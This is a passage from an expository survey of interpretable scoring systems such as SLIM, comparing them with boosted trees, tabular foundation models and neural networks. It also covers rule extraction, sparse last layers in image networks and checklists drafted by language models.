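In the paper with the sleep apnea study, Ustun and Rudin also compared SLIM with the study's eight other methods on eight datasets from a public repository. This comparison is now mainly of historical interest. The smallest dataset contains bankruptcy records of 250 firms, and the largest covers 32,561 people from a census. Other tasks include recognizing spam, poisonous mushrooms, heart disease and breast cancer.

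Ustun and Rudin used ten-fold cross-validation and tried six values of C_0, the penalty for each input. They ran eleven integer programs for each value, ten for the tests and one for the final table. The solver had at most 10 minutes per program and ran twelve at a time, so each dataset took at most an hour. On four of the eight datasets, it proved that its tables were optimal. The results below give the test error and the number of coefficients.

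| Task | SLIM | Lasso | Ridge | SVM, kernel |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breast cancer, from a biopsy | 3.4%, 2 | 3.4%, 9 | 3.4%, 9 | 3.5%, 9 |
| Poisonous mushroom | 0.0%, 7 | 0.0%, 21 | 1.7%, 113 | 0.0%, 113 |
| Bankruptcy | 0.8%, 3 | 0.0%, 3 | 0.4%, 6 | 0.4%, 6 |
| Spam | 6.3%, 34 | 10.0%, 28 | 26.3%, 57 | 13.7%, 57 |

On the biopsy data, SLIM matched Lasso's accuracy with two inputs instead of nine. The difference on the bankruptcy data amounts to two firms out of 250. SLIM's lead on the spam data is less useful than it looks, because 34 entries are too many to add up easily by hand. The other methods also may not have had suitable settings, since Ridge and Lasso with a weak penalty are both nearly ordinary logistic regression, and their errors should not be as far apart as 26.3% and 10.0%.

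Three of the seven mushroom coefficients are equal and belong to smells that exclude each other, so the table needs only five lines:

| Feature | Points |
|---|---|
| Green spore print | 4 |
| Grooves on the stalk above the ring | 2 |
| Grows in clusters | 2 |
| Broad gills | −2 |
| Smells of almond, anise or nothing | −4 |

The paper gives the rule as "poisonous if the total is above 3", which can't be right. A foul-smelling mushroom with none of these features would score 0 and count as edible, but another model in the same paper classifies all mushrooms with such smells as poisonous and is always right. The table makes sense with a threshold of −3, so a minus sign is probably missing.

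Ustun and Rudin also used Lasso to judge how much accuracy is lost by restricting coefficients to whole numbers. SLIM directly minimizes errors for a given number of inputs, so with unrestricted coefficients it should do at least as well as Lasso at every model size. Where Lasso did better, they attributed the difference to SLIM's restriction to whole numbers from −10 to 10. Lasso did better mainly in models with many inputs, on the biopsy, mammogram and heart data, probably because long models include many weak inputs and a coarse scale can't represent small differences between them. If the strongest input has 10 points, an input that deserves a twentieth of that can get only 0 or 1. Their inference is not conclusive, because SLIM minimizes errors on the training cases and the comparison uses test cases.

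None of the eight methods compared with the integer models was a neural network, so the study doesn't measure how much accuracy is lost when an integer model replaces one. It also left out random forests and boosted trees, two strong methods for this kind of data that combine many decision trees. A random forest takes a vote among trees grown on random samples of the data, while boosting adds trees one at a time, fitting each new tree to the remaining errors.

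### Predicting arrests after prison

*Interpretable Classification Models for Recidivism Prediction* (Zeng, Ustun and Rudin, 2015) included both methods. Its data came from a federal database of people released from prison in 15 American states in 1994, and 33,796 people remained after exclusions. The models used 48 yes-or-no inputs covering age, sex, criminal history and details of the sentence. The six outcomes were arrest within three years for any crime and for each of five kinds of crime. SLIM could use at most eight coefficients, and the solver had four hours for each integer program. The AUCs come from the third of the people set aside for testing.

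| Arrest for | Share arrested | SLIM | Lasso | Boosted trees | Random forest | SVM, kernel | CART tree |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any crime | 59.0% | 0.72 | 0.72 | 0.73 | 0.73 | 0.72 | 0.68 |
| Drugs | 20.0% | 0.74 | 0.74 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.73 | 0.59 |
| General violence | 19.1% | 0.71 | 0.72 | 0.72 | 0.71 | 0.70 | 0.56 |
| Domestic violence | 3.5% | 0.76 | 0.77 | 0.78 | 0.64 | 0.77 | 0.53 |
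| Sexual violence | 3.0% | 0.70 | 0.72 | 0.70 | 0.54 | 0.69 | 0.51 |
| Fatal violence | 0.7% | 0.62 | 0.67 | 0.70 | 0.50 | 0.69 | 0.50 |

SLIM came within 0.02 of the best method for every outcome except fatal violence, where it was 0.08 behind. The test data contained only about 80 arrests for fatal violence, so all the figures for that outcome are uncertain.

Zeng and colleagues drew each method's ROC curve through 19 separately trained models, a procedure used only for SLIM in the sleep apnea study. SLIM's AUC of 0.72 therefore describes a set of 19 scoring tables rather than any single one. The procedure may also explain why random forests did no better than chance on fatal violence. If every forest predicts "no arrest" for almost everyone, the AUC will be close to 0.5. Ranking people by the share of trees that voted for an arrest might have given a much higher AUC.

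Rudin and Ustun, in *Optimized Scoring Systems*, print one of the SLIM tables for predicting any arrest. It gives 2 points for being 18 to 24 at release, 2 for at least five earlier arrests and 1 for an earlier arrest for a misdemeanor. It subtracts 1 point for having no earlier arrests and 1 for being 40 or over. The table predicts an arrest if the total is above 1, as it is for a 22-year-old with a single earlier arrest. On the test data, it flagged 76.6% of the people whom police arrested again and 44.5% of those they did not. Zeng and colleagues found similar rates for Lasso and CART models of comparable length and suspected that no model could do much better with these data, which may partly explain why SLIM gives up little accuracy here.

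### Boosted trees and networks for tables

Newer comparisons test SLIM against stronger models. *Model Multiplicity and Predictive Arbitrariness in Recidivism Risk Assessment* (Singh and Castillo, 2026) compares it with CatBoost, a widely used program for boosted trees that an outside audit had recommended for prisons in Catalonia. The data cover 17,542 releases from those prisons, where staff record 43 risk factors for each inmate. The 1,881 test cases are people released in 2019, and the training cases are all from earlier years. This is a harder test than a random split because conditions can change over time.

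The main measure was balanced accuracy, the average of the shares of reoffenders and non-reoffenders that a model classifies correctly. On new people, SLIM reached 70.0% and CatBoost 70.7%. The gap was larger on the training data, 75.8% against 78.1%, so part of CatBoost's advantage did not carry over. After four hours, the solver had not proved that SLIM's tables were optimal.

*Gradient Boosted Risk Scores* (Georgantas and Richiardi, 2026) introduces GBRS, a point score built with boosting instead of integer programming. Each step adds a rule with one cutoff, such as "age 60 or over", and the program then merges repeated rules into one table. The paper compares GBRS with AutoScore, which turns regression coefficients into points, and with XGBoost, another boosted-tree program. The figures are average AUCs over 50 random splits of the data.

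| Dataset | GBRS | AutoScore | Logistic regression | XGBoost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UK Biobank | 0.743 | 0.720 | 0.745 | 0.756 |
| Cardio | 0.786 | 0.784 | 0.782 | 0.801 |
| Diabetes | 0.817 | 0.801 | 0.825 | 0.820 |
| HELOC (credit) | 0.776 | 0.764 | 0.789 | 0.801 |

GBRS trailed XGBoost by 0.003 to 0.025. Georgantas and Richiardi tuned XGBoost for each dataset but used fixed settings for GBRS, so tuning might have narrowed the gap. The GBRS tables are also harder to use than SLIM's, because they contained 17 rules on average for these four tasks and their points are decimals. In a heart failure example, patients get 0.3 points if they are in their fifties, 0.9 if they are in their sixties and 1.6 if they are 70 or older. Multiplying the points by ten makes them whole numbers, but users then have to add values such as 3, 9 and 16.

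Readable models that don't need to fit on a card can do even better. *Target leakage, not model class, explains reported accuracy in survey-based cardiovascular screening* (2026) tests an explainable boosting machine, which adds up readable curves much like the model that Caruana and colleagues used on the pneumonia records. Its AUC was 0.8430, compared with 0.8439 for CatBoost and 0.8432 for an ordinary neural network. TabICL, a newer kind of network for tables, reached 0.8440 but took about 19 minutes to score 88,413 people, while the explainable boosting machine took a tenth of a second. Replacing the ordinary neural network with the readable model lowered AUC by only 0.0002 in this case, though the readable model used curves instead of a few whole-number points.

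TabICL and the better-known TabPFN are tabular foundation models, which are networks trained in advance on many tables. Users supply their own past cases along with the new ones, and the network predicts the new outcomes without further training. These networks have begun to outperform boosted trees. *A Mechanistic Study of Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) reports an average score of 0.854 for TabPFN and 0.828 for XGBoost on 49 datasets. In *Tabular Foundation Models for Credit Risk Prediction* (2026), TabPFN-3 had a higher average AUC than CatBoost on 13 of 14 loan-default datasets. *TabTune* (2025) puts the typical gain at 2 to 4 percentage points of accuracy.

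The gain depends on the dataset. According to *iLTM* (2025), the older TabPFN v2 scored higher than XGBoost on a set of German credit records (0.787 to 0.774) but lower on electricity data (0.953 to 0.980).

The new networks' gains are over boosted trees rather than point scores. They can't be added to the 0.003 to 0.025 gap between GBRS and XGBoost, because the datasets and some of the measures differ. But if the networks keep their lead, a point score that performs about as well as boosted trees will fall short of the best available method.

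### Why a simple model may be just as good

Rudin and Ustun object to the common assumption that a model people can't read must be more accurate than one they can. They argue that companies selling secret models benefit from this belief and have little reason to test it. In their experience, most methods reach similar AUCs on a given problem when nobody restricts the form or size of the models. Differences appear when users add requirements, as the doctors did for sleep apnea and seizures.

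Their explanation goes back to the statistician Leo Breiman, who pointed out that many different models often predict almost equally well. He called this the Rashomon effect, after a film in which witnesses give conflicting but credible accounts of a crime. The Rashomon set now means all models of a certain kind whose error is within a chosen tolerance of the best. If the set is large and varied, Rudin and Ustun see "no inherent reason" for it to exclude readable models. For Vidal and Ferry, the question is then which of the accurate models to choose.

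Such sets can be large for two reasons. First, inputs often overlap. Someone with five earlier arrests usually also has an early first arrest and several prison terms, so a model can use one of these inputs in place of another with little loss of accuracy. Second, outcomes depend partly on events that no input records, such as whether a released prisoner finds work. This limits how accurate any model can be, and very different models can come close to that limit.

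The argument makes a readable and accurate model plausible, but it doesn't prove that one exists for a particular problem. The set of nearly optimal models also varies in size between datasets. *Be Intentional About Fairness!* (2025) draws linear models at random and counts how many are nearly as good as the best. On census and health data, most met this standard even with a strict tolerance. On German credit records, many fell short even with the loosest tolerance tested.

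### Searching the set of near-equal tables

Integer programming can replace this general argument with a search. In *Fairness and Sparsity within Rashomon sets*, Langlade, Ferry and colleagues (2025) first use SLIM without a penalty on inputs to find the lowest possible error. They then limit the error to that minimum plus a tolerance and use the solver to search for tables with at most a certain number of coefficients. If the solver proves that none exist, any table that short must lose more accuracy than the tolerance allows.

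The tolerance is a share of the difference in errors between the best table and a rule that always predicts the more common outcome. Suppose the best table makes 150 errors on 500 cases and the simple rule makes 225, a difference of 75. A tolerance of 20% then allows tables with up to 165 errors. A tolerance of 1% sets the limit at 150.75, so it allows only tables that tie with the best.

On the COMPAS records of repeat offending, tables needed at least 14 nonzero coefficients to come within the 1% tolerance, while five were enough at 20%. On records of credit card debt, no table with nine coefficients came within 1%, but some came within 5%. Langlade and colleagues conclude that greater sparsity involves some loss of accuracy.

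This limits Rudin and Ustun's claim but does not refute it. Each search used only 500 training cases and measured error on those same cases, so some of the 14 coefficients probably fit chance patterns in the sample and would not help classify new people. In the invented example, accepting a 20% tolerance adds at most 15 errors in 500, or three percentage points, and the loss on new cases could be smaller. Most users have no reason to insist on the last fraction of a point of training accuracy, which a five-line table can't provide.

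Short tables can also make it harder to balance predictions across racial groups. The most balanced COMPAS table with five coefficients and a 20% tolerance still predicted reoffending more often for African-Americans than for other people, by an average of 18.7 percentage points over the samples. Longer tables offered a wider range of choices.

Singh and Castillo compared 78 tables with similar accuracy and similar differences in error rates between groups to see how the choice of table affects individuals. The points varied widely between tables, but two tables picked at random gave the same prediction for 91% of the people in the test data. All 78 tables gave the same prediction for nearly 70% of the people.

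Models can be equally accurate without agreeing this often. Three models that each misclassify a third of all people might each be wrong about a different third. Each person would then get one wrong prediction and two right ones, so only one of the three pairs of models would agree about that person. The Catalan tables agreed far more often because they tended to be wrong about the same people. Singh and Castillo suspect that their additional requirements, such as a ban on negative points for risk factors, helped.

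For the remaining 30% or so of inmates, most of whom were close to the threshold, the prediction depends on which of 78 equally defensible tables the prison adopts. Singh and Castillo propose giving each inmate the lowest risk that any of the tables assigns. This policy had a balanced accuracy of 70.6% and cut the false positive rate from SLIM's 43.0% to 27.8%, but it missed 31.1% of reoffenders, compared with 17.0% for SLIM. It is also less convenient than using a single card.

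### Which data the claim covers

Much of the favorable evidence comes from the inventors of these methods and from a few public datasets. A perfect score on the mushroom dataset is weak evidence of accuracy on harder problems. Recidivism is harder to predict, but no method can predict it very accurately, so all methods score about the same. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (2026) tests sixteen interpretable methods on 216 datasets and notes that such systematic evaluations are still rare. It also finds that methods that optimize for sparsity take much longer to train.

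Interactions between inputs are a more basic difficulty. Suppose a treatment helps people who have a disease and harms people who don't. The outcome is good for people with both the disease and the treatment and for people with neither, and bad for everyone else. With λ_1 points for the disease and λ_2 for the treatment, the totals are:

| Case | Total | Required |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | λ_0 | above 0 |
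| Both | λ_0 + λ_1 + λ_2 | above 0 |
| Disease only | λ_0 + λ_1 | below 0 |
| Treatment only | λ_0 + λ_2 | below 0 |

The first two totals add up to 2λ_0 + λ_1 + λ_2, and so do the last two. That sum would have to be both above and below zero, so no choice of points works. Developers can add an input for "disease and treatment together", but they have to know that the pair matters or give the solver every pair, which means 1,128 pairs for 48 inputs.

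Boosted trees find such combinations on their own. GBRS can fit a curve in a single input by using several cutoffs, but it can't represent interactions between inputs. This difference may explain some of XGBoost's larger leads. When Georgantas and Richiardi predicted amounts instead of yes-or-no outcomes, XGBoost's error was 16% lower than GBRS's on housing data and 24% lower on insurance data.

Preparing the inputs by hand also makes the methods look more alike. Zeng and colleagues reduced a database with 6,427 columns to 48 yes-or-no questions based on well-known risk factors. They left out drug treatment, for example, because fewer than 14% of the prisoners had a valid entry. Every method received the same 48 answers, so a complex model could not use patterns in the discarded data. The researchers tested part of this effect by restoring continuous inputs such as exact age. Most results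 barely changed, but the kernel SVM improved by 7.7% on fatal violence. The study therefore supports the narrower claim that a short table loses little accuracy once experts have chosen good questions.

### Why points on pixels and sound samples fail

Nobody has asked such questions in advance when the data are raw pixels. Consider a camera with four pixels in a row, each 1 if bright and 0 if dark. The object to detect is a bar that covers two neighboring pixels. Suppose the table computes

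total = 2·x_1 + 2·x_2 − x_3 − x_4 − 1

and reports a bar if the total is above zero. Moving the bar changes the total:

| Bright pixels | Total | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | 3 | bar |
| 2 and 3 | 0 | no bar |
| 3 and 4 | −3 | no bar |

The table assigns points to pixel positions, so the same object can get a different total when it moves. Giving every pixel the same number of points would make the total independent of position, but the table would then only count bright pixels and could not distinguish a bar from two separate dots.

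No other choice of points solves the problem. The two bars, one on pixels 1 and 2 and the other on pixels 3 and 4, together use each pixel once. The two pairs of dots, one on pixels 1 and 3 and the other on pixels 2 and 4, also use each pixel once. The totals for the two bars therefore have the same sum as the totals for the two pairs of dots, but correct classification requires the first sum to be above zero and the second to be below it. The same contradiction arose with the treatment.

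Sound leads to a similar result. A recording is a long list of positive and negative air pressure values. Delaying a steady tone of 440 vibrations per second by half a vibration, about 1.1 milliseconds, reverses the sign of every value in its recording. The tone sounds the same to a listener, but if the values contributed 5 points before the delay, they contribute −5 after it. A table can recognize both versions only if λ_0 is above 5. But then it also classifies silence as the tone, because all the values are zero and the total is λ_0.

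Both arguments hold for any coefficients, including those of a logistic regression that uses every pixel, so whole numbers and short tables do not cause the problem. The model needs inputs that describe the object wherever it appears, such as "two neighboring pixels are bright". With that single input, one point is enough to detect the bar. The seizure score works this way, because a clinician first identifies named patterns in the EEG. A neural network could do that step instead.

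## Combining neural networks with integer scores

One way to combine neural networks with integer scores is to have a network recognize the findings that a points table scores. Researchers have also converted trained networks into point-scoring rules, reduced the last step of an image network to a short sum with simple weights, and used language models to propose checklist items.

### Converting a trained network into rules

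In *Extracting Refined Rules from Knowledge-Based Neural Networks*, Towell and Shavlik (1993) built rules written by experts into the connections of a network, trained the network on data to correct them, and then converted the trained network back into rules. Each extracted rule, called an M-of-N rule, has the form "at least M of these N conditions are true." It amounts to a scoring system with one point for each true condition and a threshold of M.

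The method converts one unit at a time. Suppose a unit has five yes-or-no inputs, A to E, with weights of 3.1, 2.9, 3.0, 0.3 and 0.2, and switches on when the weighted sum is above 5. The method first groups similar weights and replaces each weight with its group's average, which is 3.0 for A, B and C, and 0.25 for D and E. It then drops any group that can't affect the result. A, B and C together contribute 0, 3, 6 or 9. D and E add at most 0.5, which can't lift a sum of 3 above 5, so the method drops them. Averaging may have shifted some sums, so the method readjusts the thresholds on the training data. The remaining rule is "at least 2 of A, B and C".

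The result is a set of linked rules rather than a single table, because a condition in one rule can be the outcome of another. These intermediate outcomes have names only because the network started from experts' rules. In an ordinary network, the same procedure might produce a condition such as "at least 2 of hidden units 3, 5 and 8", from which a user would learn very little.

Towell and Shavlik's earlier paper, *Interpretation of Artificial Neural Networks* (1991), reports tests on molecular biology problems. The extracted rules were nearly as accurate as the network and better than rules from a program that corrected the experts' rules directly. The 1993 paper adds that the extracted rules were also better than those from earlier extraction methods.

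Equally accurate models can still disagree about individual cases, so using extracted rules in place of the network is safer than treating them as an explanation of what the network does.

### Measuring a drawing before scoring it

The clock-drawing test, for example, produces a raw signal that becomes usable once a program converts it into findings. Doctors use the test to look for signs of Alzheimer's disease, Parkinson's disease and other conditions that affect thinking. A patient draws a clock showing ten past eleven and then copies a printed clock showing the same time. The two drawings take less than two minutes in all.

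In the digital version, the patient writes with a pen that contains a small camera. According to *Digital Clock Drawing as an Alzheimer’s Disease Susceptibility Biomarker*, the pen works out its position from a faint dot pattern on the paper every 12 milliseconds, or 5,000 times per minute of drawing. Assigning points to single positions would fail, just as it does with pixels. But the length of a pause and the number of missing digits don't depend on where the patient draws, so a scoring table can use them as inputs.

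*Interpretable Machine Learning Models for the Digital Clock Drawing Test* (2016), by William Souillard-Mandar and co-authors, follows this approach. Software computes many features from the pen strokes. People chose in advance which properties to measure, so the features have clear meanings. The researchers used these features to build short scoring systems, including SLIM tables. Their models substantially outperformed automated versions of the scoring systems that clinicians already used.

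Photographs are harder to measure in this way, so newer methods use networks to find the named properties. In *Show and Tell*, Benou and Riklin Raviv (2025) use a language model to list visual concepts for each class. They then draw a red circle around one spot in a training image and use CLIP to score how well each concept describes that spot. Repeating this over a grid of positions gives a map for every concept. A new layer learns to produce such maps from the features of an existing image network. The model then condenses each map into one number, and a sparse last layer adds up the numbers for each class.

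The concept lists were long, with 370 concepts for the bird photographs and 4,741 for ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs in 1,000 categories. Benou and Riklin Raviv report higher accuracy than earlier concept models without maps and, in some cases, than the original network. A user can lower a concept's value in one part of the image and see how the answer changes. However, the last layer has fractional weights, so this is a concept bottleneck model with a sparse sum, not a points table.

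### Which reading errors change the answer

When a network supplies the findings, its mistakes become wrong inputs to the table. Suppose a network reads five findings from an image, each reading is right 90% of the time, and the errors are independent. All five are then right in 0.9⁵, or about 59%, of cases. In the other 41%, the table receives at least one wrong input, but many of these errors don't change the answer.

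Suppose each finding is worth one point and the table flags patients with at least three. A single missed finding changes the answer only for a patient who really has exactly three, and a single false finding only for one who has exactly two. Counting all possible combinations of errors gives these probabilities:

| Findings really present | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chance that reading errors change the answer | 0.9% | 4.7% | 22.5% | 22.5% | 4.7% | 0.9% |

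The system can therefore be more reliable than its individual readings in clear cases and much less reliable in borderline ones. Its overall error rate depends on how many patients are near the threshold.

Errors also matter more when a finding carries more points. In the 2HELPS2B seizure score, brief rhythmic discharges are worth 2 points. If a network read the EEG and missed them, a patient's score would drop from 3 to 1, and the predicted risk from 50% to 12%. An error affects treatment only if it moves the score across a cutoff for action. Under the monitoring times that Struck and colleagues recommend, missing a one-point finding would not change monitoring for a patient with a true score of 4, but would cut it from 12 hours to one for a patient with a true score of 1.

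Reading errors are rarely independent, since one blurred photograph can spoil every reading. In the extreme case, all five readings are right together 90% of the time and wrong together 10% of the time. The share of cases with five correct readings then rises from 59% to 90%. But the chance of a wrong answer becomes 10% for every patient, including those with all five findings or none, for whom it was below 1%. The accuracy for each separate finding is the same whether or not errors are independent, so developers need to test the complete system.

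The skin cancer study by Coppola and colleagues tested the checklist with the network's findings in place of the experts'. The checklist then missed ten more of the 101 melanomas and raised 13 more false alarms. The loss was fairly small for a weak network, partly because the checklist needed only one point to flag a lesion, and most melanomas had several suspicious findings that the network could detect.

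One remedy is to fit the points to the network's predicted findings instead of the experts' findings, much as sequential training does in a concept bottleneck model. But the points are then tailored to that network, and replacing it may require a new table.

### Shortening the last layer of an image network

An image classifier usually ends with a weighted sum for each class. In ResNet-50, a common design, each sum combines 2,048 features that the earlier layers compute from the image. With 1,000 classes, the last layer has more than two million weights.

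Wong, Santurkar and Mądry (2021), in *Leveraging Sparse Linear Layers for Debuggable Deep Networks*, left the features as they were and fitted a new last layer with a penalty on its weights. For a simple numerical prediction with weights β, the method minimizes

½·(average squared error) + λ·[½·(1 − α)·(sum of β_j²) + α·(sum of |β_j|)]

Penalizing the sum of absolute values sets many weights to exactly zero, and a larger λ removes more of them. For classification, the researchers used the corresponding loss for predicted probabilities. They fitted a series of layers from empty to full and picked the sparsest one whose accuracy was within 5% of the best.

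On ImageNet, accuracy fell from 74.0% to 72.2% with only 20 to 30 features per class. The drop was larger on ten types of scene, from 83.3% to 77.4%. A language network that recognized insults improved from 72.7% to 77.1%.

Keeping the full layer and looking only at its largest weights can be misleading. When Wong and colleagues kept just the ten largest weights per class on ImageNet, the full layer's accuracy dropped to 58.5%, compared with 69.8% for the sparse layer. In a network that classified film reviews as positive or negative, the five largest weights gave 53.1% accuracy with the full layer, hardly better than guessing, and 90.4% with the sparse layer.

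A sparse last layer can also expose a fault in a network. Wong and colleagues examined a network for detecting abusive comments that its developers had trained not to treat mentions of religion, nationality or sexual identity as signs of abuse. The sparse layer showed that the network instead treated such words as evidence that a comment was harmless. The researchers confirmed this by adding the word "christianity" to abusive comments. In one case this lowered the score from 0.52 to 0.49, below the cutoff for abuse.

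### From fractional weights to −1, 0 and 1

Even a short sum is hard to follow if its weights are numbers like 0.37 and −1.82. In *Q-SENN*, Norrenbrock, Rudolph and Rosenhahn (2023) allow only three relations between a feature and a class: for, against or neutral. They train an ordinary network with an added loss that encourages its features to respond to different parts of the image. They then select 50 features, fit a sparse last layer and keep only the largest weights, on average five per class. The size of each remaining weight is replaced with the average size, so weights of 0.9, 0.7 and −0.8 become 0.8, 0.8 and −0.8. The remaining weights then differ only in sign, though each class also has its own constant.

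After fixing the last layer, the researchers retrain the rest of the network so its features adapt to the new weights. They repeat this cycle several times. Since 50 features have to cover 200 bird species, most features must describe something that several species share.

Norrenbrock, Kaiser and colleagues (2025), in *QPM*, simplify the last layer further. Every class gets exactly five features, each with a weight of 1, and there are no negative weights or constants. A class's score is just the sum of its five feature values. The program chooses 50 of the 2,048 features and assigns them to classes by maximizing

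(correlation of features with their assigned classes) − (similarity among the chosen features) + (bonus for features that respond to a small area)

No two classes may have the same five features. Like SLIM, this is an optimization over discrete choices. A solver took less than four hours for the birds and about eleven hours for ImageNet on a slightly simplified version of the problem. Spending three days on the full version improved the objective by only 0.5%, and the resulting bird classifiers were no more accurate.

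SLIM fits points to fixed inputs, whereas QPM fixes its table early and then retrains the network to produce inputs that fit the table. QPM's inputs are also graded values such as 0.7 instead of yes-or-no answers, so a user can see which features count but can't add up whole points on a card.

*CHiQPM* (Norrenbrock, Kaiser and colleagues, 2025) also requires many similar classes to share four of their five features, so that a single feature distinguishes them. The comparison below also includes the SLDD-Model, an earlier design from the same group that retrains the features but allows fractional weights. The last three columns give the share of images classified correctly.

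| Last layer | Weights | Features per class | Birds | Cars | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unrestricted | fractional | 2,048 | 86.6% | 92.1% | 76.1% |
| Sparse, features not retrained | fractional | 5 | 78.0% | 86.8% | 58.0% |
| SLDD-Model | fractional | 5 | 84.5% | 91.1% | 72.7% |
| Q-SENN | −1, 0 or 1 | 5 | 84.7% | 91.5% | 74.3% |
| QPM | 0 or 1 | 5 | 85.1% | 91.8% | 74.2% |
| CHiQPM | 0 or 1 | 5 | 85.3% | 91.9% | 75.3% |

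Limiting each class to five features without retraining the features lowered accuracy on ImageNet by 18 percentage points. Retraining them recovered most of that loss. Restricting the weights to a few whole numbers did not lower accuracy further, as all three discrete models were more accurate than the SLDD-Model. CHiQPM came within 1.3 points of the unrestricted network's accuracy on birds and within 0.8 on ImageNet. These losses are small for such a large simplification, though it affects only the last layer.

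A last layer with few features can help when the training images are misleading. The *Q-SENN* paper uses the bird photographs with swapped backgrounds from Koh and colleagues' test. The unrestricted network identified 39.4% of the birds, and Q-SENN identified 67.3%. A model with so few features is less able to learn every background. The whole-number weights did not contribute to this result, because the same procedure with fractional weights reached 70.0%.

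CHiQPM can also give several classes as its answer when it is unsure. It uses conformal prediction, which sets the size of the answer on separate test cases so that it includes the correct class at a chosen rate. CHiQPM forms its sets from classes that share the strongest features in the image, such as several species of black bird. To include the right species about 88% of the time, it needed an average of 1.2 species, about the same as a standard method. At about 95%, restricting the sets to species with shared features made them much larger, with an average of 9.1 species compared with 2.4 for the standard method, which has no such restriction.

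### Checklists proposed by language models

*Automatic Construction of Clinical Scoring Systems with LLM Agents* (Ruhrberg Estévez, Chiu and van der Schaar, 2026) uses a neural network to write a score, but the finished score does not include the network. The method, AgentScore, starts from hospital records with named columns. A good rule may combine these columns in a way that nobody has prepared, such as a ratio of two measurements or a fall over time. Trying every combination would take too long, so a language model suggests the ones that make medical sense.

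The language model, GPT-5 in the main experiments, receives a description of the data and summary statistics but no individual patient records. It proposes rules in a fixed format that allows cutoffs, ranges, ratios, changes over time and short "and" or "or" combinations. An ordinary program then calculates each rule's AUC and discards any rule that barely predicts the outcome.

The program also removes near-duplicate rules. For each pair of rules, it looks at the patients with the outcome and divides the number flagged by both rules by the number flagged by at least one. If one rule flags 40 of these patients, another flags 50, and 30 are flagged by both, the overlap is 30/60, or 0.5. The program keeps a new rule only if its overlap is below a set limit.

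A second language model rejects rules that are medically implausible, and a third assembles a short checklist from the rest. The program tests the checklist on patients set aside for this purpose, and the third model revises it based on the results. Every rule is worth one point, so the final checklist is an M-of-N rule like those of Towell and Shavlik. One example is the checklist for people with cystic fibrosis, an inherited lung disease. In it, FEV1 is the amount of air a person can blow out in one second, as a percentage of the normal amount.

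| Condition | Points |
|---|---|
| FEV1 at least 15% below the best value in five years | 1 |
| FEV1 of 50% or less | 1 |
| FEV1 of 30% or less | 1 |
| Intravenous antibiotics for at least 15 days in hospital or 20 days at home | 1 |

A total of 2 or more means a high risk of death. A patient with an FEV1 of 28% meets the second and third conditions, which is enough to put them at high risk. Doctors already use an FEV1 below 30% as a warning sign, so the checklist keeps that rule and adds other ways to reach the threshold.

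Ruhrberg Estévez and colleagues compared AgentScore with other methods on eight tasks from two public collections of hospital records, MIMIC-IV and eICU. The tasks included predicting deaths, long stays and the need for certain treatments. One of the other methods, Optimal Checklists, also gives one point per rule, but it uses integer programming to select rules from a fixed list.

| Method | Mean AUC | Tasks on which AgentScore did better |
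|---|---|---|
| Decision tree | 0.73 | 2 of 8 |
| Logistic regression | 0.72 | 4 of 8 |
| AutoScore | 0.72 | 2 of 8 |
| AgentScore | 0.71 | – |
| FasterRisk | 0.68 | 7 of 8 |
| RiskSLIM | 0.66 | 7 of 8 |
| Optimal Checklists | 0.62 | 5 of 8 |

The paper's claim that AgentScore outperforms existing score-building methods depends on leaving out AutoScore, which also produces whole-number points but was more accurate on six of the eight tasks. Ruhrberg Estévez and colleagues put AutoScore in a separate group because its tables have more categories and larger point values. That distinction is reasonable for someone who wants to memorize a score, but less so for someone with a printed card. AgentScore's lead over RiskSLIM also doesn't show that exact optimization is inferior, because in the main comparison RiskSLIM was limited to fixed inputs while AgentScore could build new ones.

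When a language model wrote the checklist alone, without testing the rules on data, the mean AUC fell from 0.71 to 0.59. Leaving out the revisions or the overlap limit lowered it only to 0.69. In two further tests, AgentScore learned from one group of patients and made predictions for another. It predicted deaths in intensive care with a higher AUC than two established scores, and a checklist it learned from British cystic fibrosis patients did better than existing guidelines on Canadian patients.

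The researchers also asked 18 clinicians from six countries to compare four AgentScore checklists with matching FasterRisk tables, assuming that both predicted equally well. The clinicians found AgentScore closer to the reasoning in medical guidelines in 85% of the comparisons and easier to use at the bedside in 71%, and they would rather have put it into practice in 81%. Asked for an overall preference, 67% of the clinicians chose AgentScore, 6% chose FasterRisk and 28% had none. The 72 comparisons per question came from only 18 people, so they are weaker evidence than 72 independent opinions. The survey also measured clinicians' preferences, not how well they would use the checklists.

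AgentScore may miss a useful pattern that no one has described, because its language model can suggest only relationships that it can put into words. Unlike SLIM, AgentScore also can't prove that its checklist is the best one available. Its advantage is that every line of the checklist means something to a doctor.

### When the features have no names

The image networks with short last layers lack this advantage because their features come from training, and nobody decides beforehand what each one should stand for. When such a network sums five equally weighted features, a user can understand only that last step. They can see that feature 7 counts toward a species without knowing what feature 7 detects.

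The meaning of a feature sometimes seems clear. QPM gave two similar birds, the shiny cowbird and the bronzed cowbird, four features in common and one that differed. The differing feature responded to the bronzed cowbird's red eye, which birdwatchers also use to tell the two apart. When the red eye wasn't visible, the model could mistake a bronzed cowbird for another species, as one would expect from its table.

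But the same feature also responded to other things in less similar species. Norrenbrock and colleagues found that its link with red eyes was strong between the two cowbirds and weakened as they included more distant species. They acknowledge that QPM's features generally respond to several unrelated properties. The label "red eye" would therefore be wrong for some birds, even though the feature's weight is the same whole number everywhere.

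Automatic naming gives useful hints about what the features mean, but the names aren't yet reliable enough to print on a scoring card. Norrenbrock and colleagues used CLIP to match Q-SENN's features with the 312 attributes that people had labeled in the bird photographs. For each feature, they ranked the attributes by how strongly the human labels were related to it. CLIP's match ranked 43rd on average, compared with about 156th for a random choice. Among attributes of a single type, such as wing colors, its average rank was 2.7, compared with 7.3 for chance.

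Pictures can help people understand a feature that has no name. Wong and colleagues showed volunteers visualizations of five features that a network used for an unnamed class, then asked which of three photographs the network would match most strongly with that class. The volunteers chose correctly 63% of the time with the sparse last layer and 36% with the full one, compared with 33% for guessing. Sparsity made the network easier to predict, but the volunteers were still wrong more than a third of the time.

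Names can also be wrong in models that have them from the start. In *Clarity*, Panousis and Marcos (2026) found that concept models that use only a few concepts for each image often sacrificed correct concepts for high accuracy. They measure precision, the share of the concepts in use that apply to the image. If a model identifies a bird from five concepts and only two apply, its precision is 40%, even if the species is right. The usual measure, the share of all concepts predicted correctly, can hide these errors. For a photograph with 30 of 312 attributes, a model that predicts none of them is still right about the other 282, or 90% of the total.

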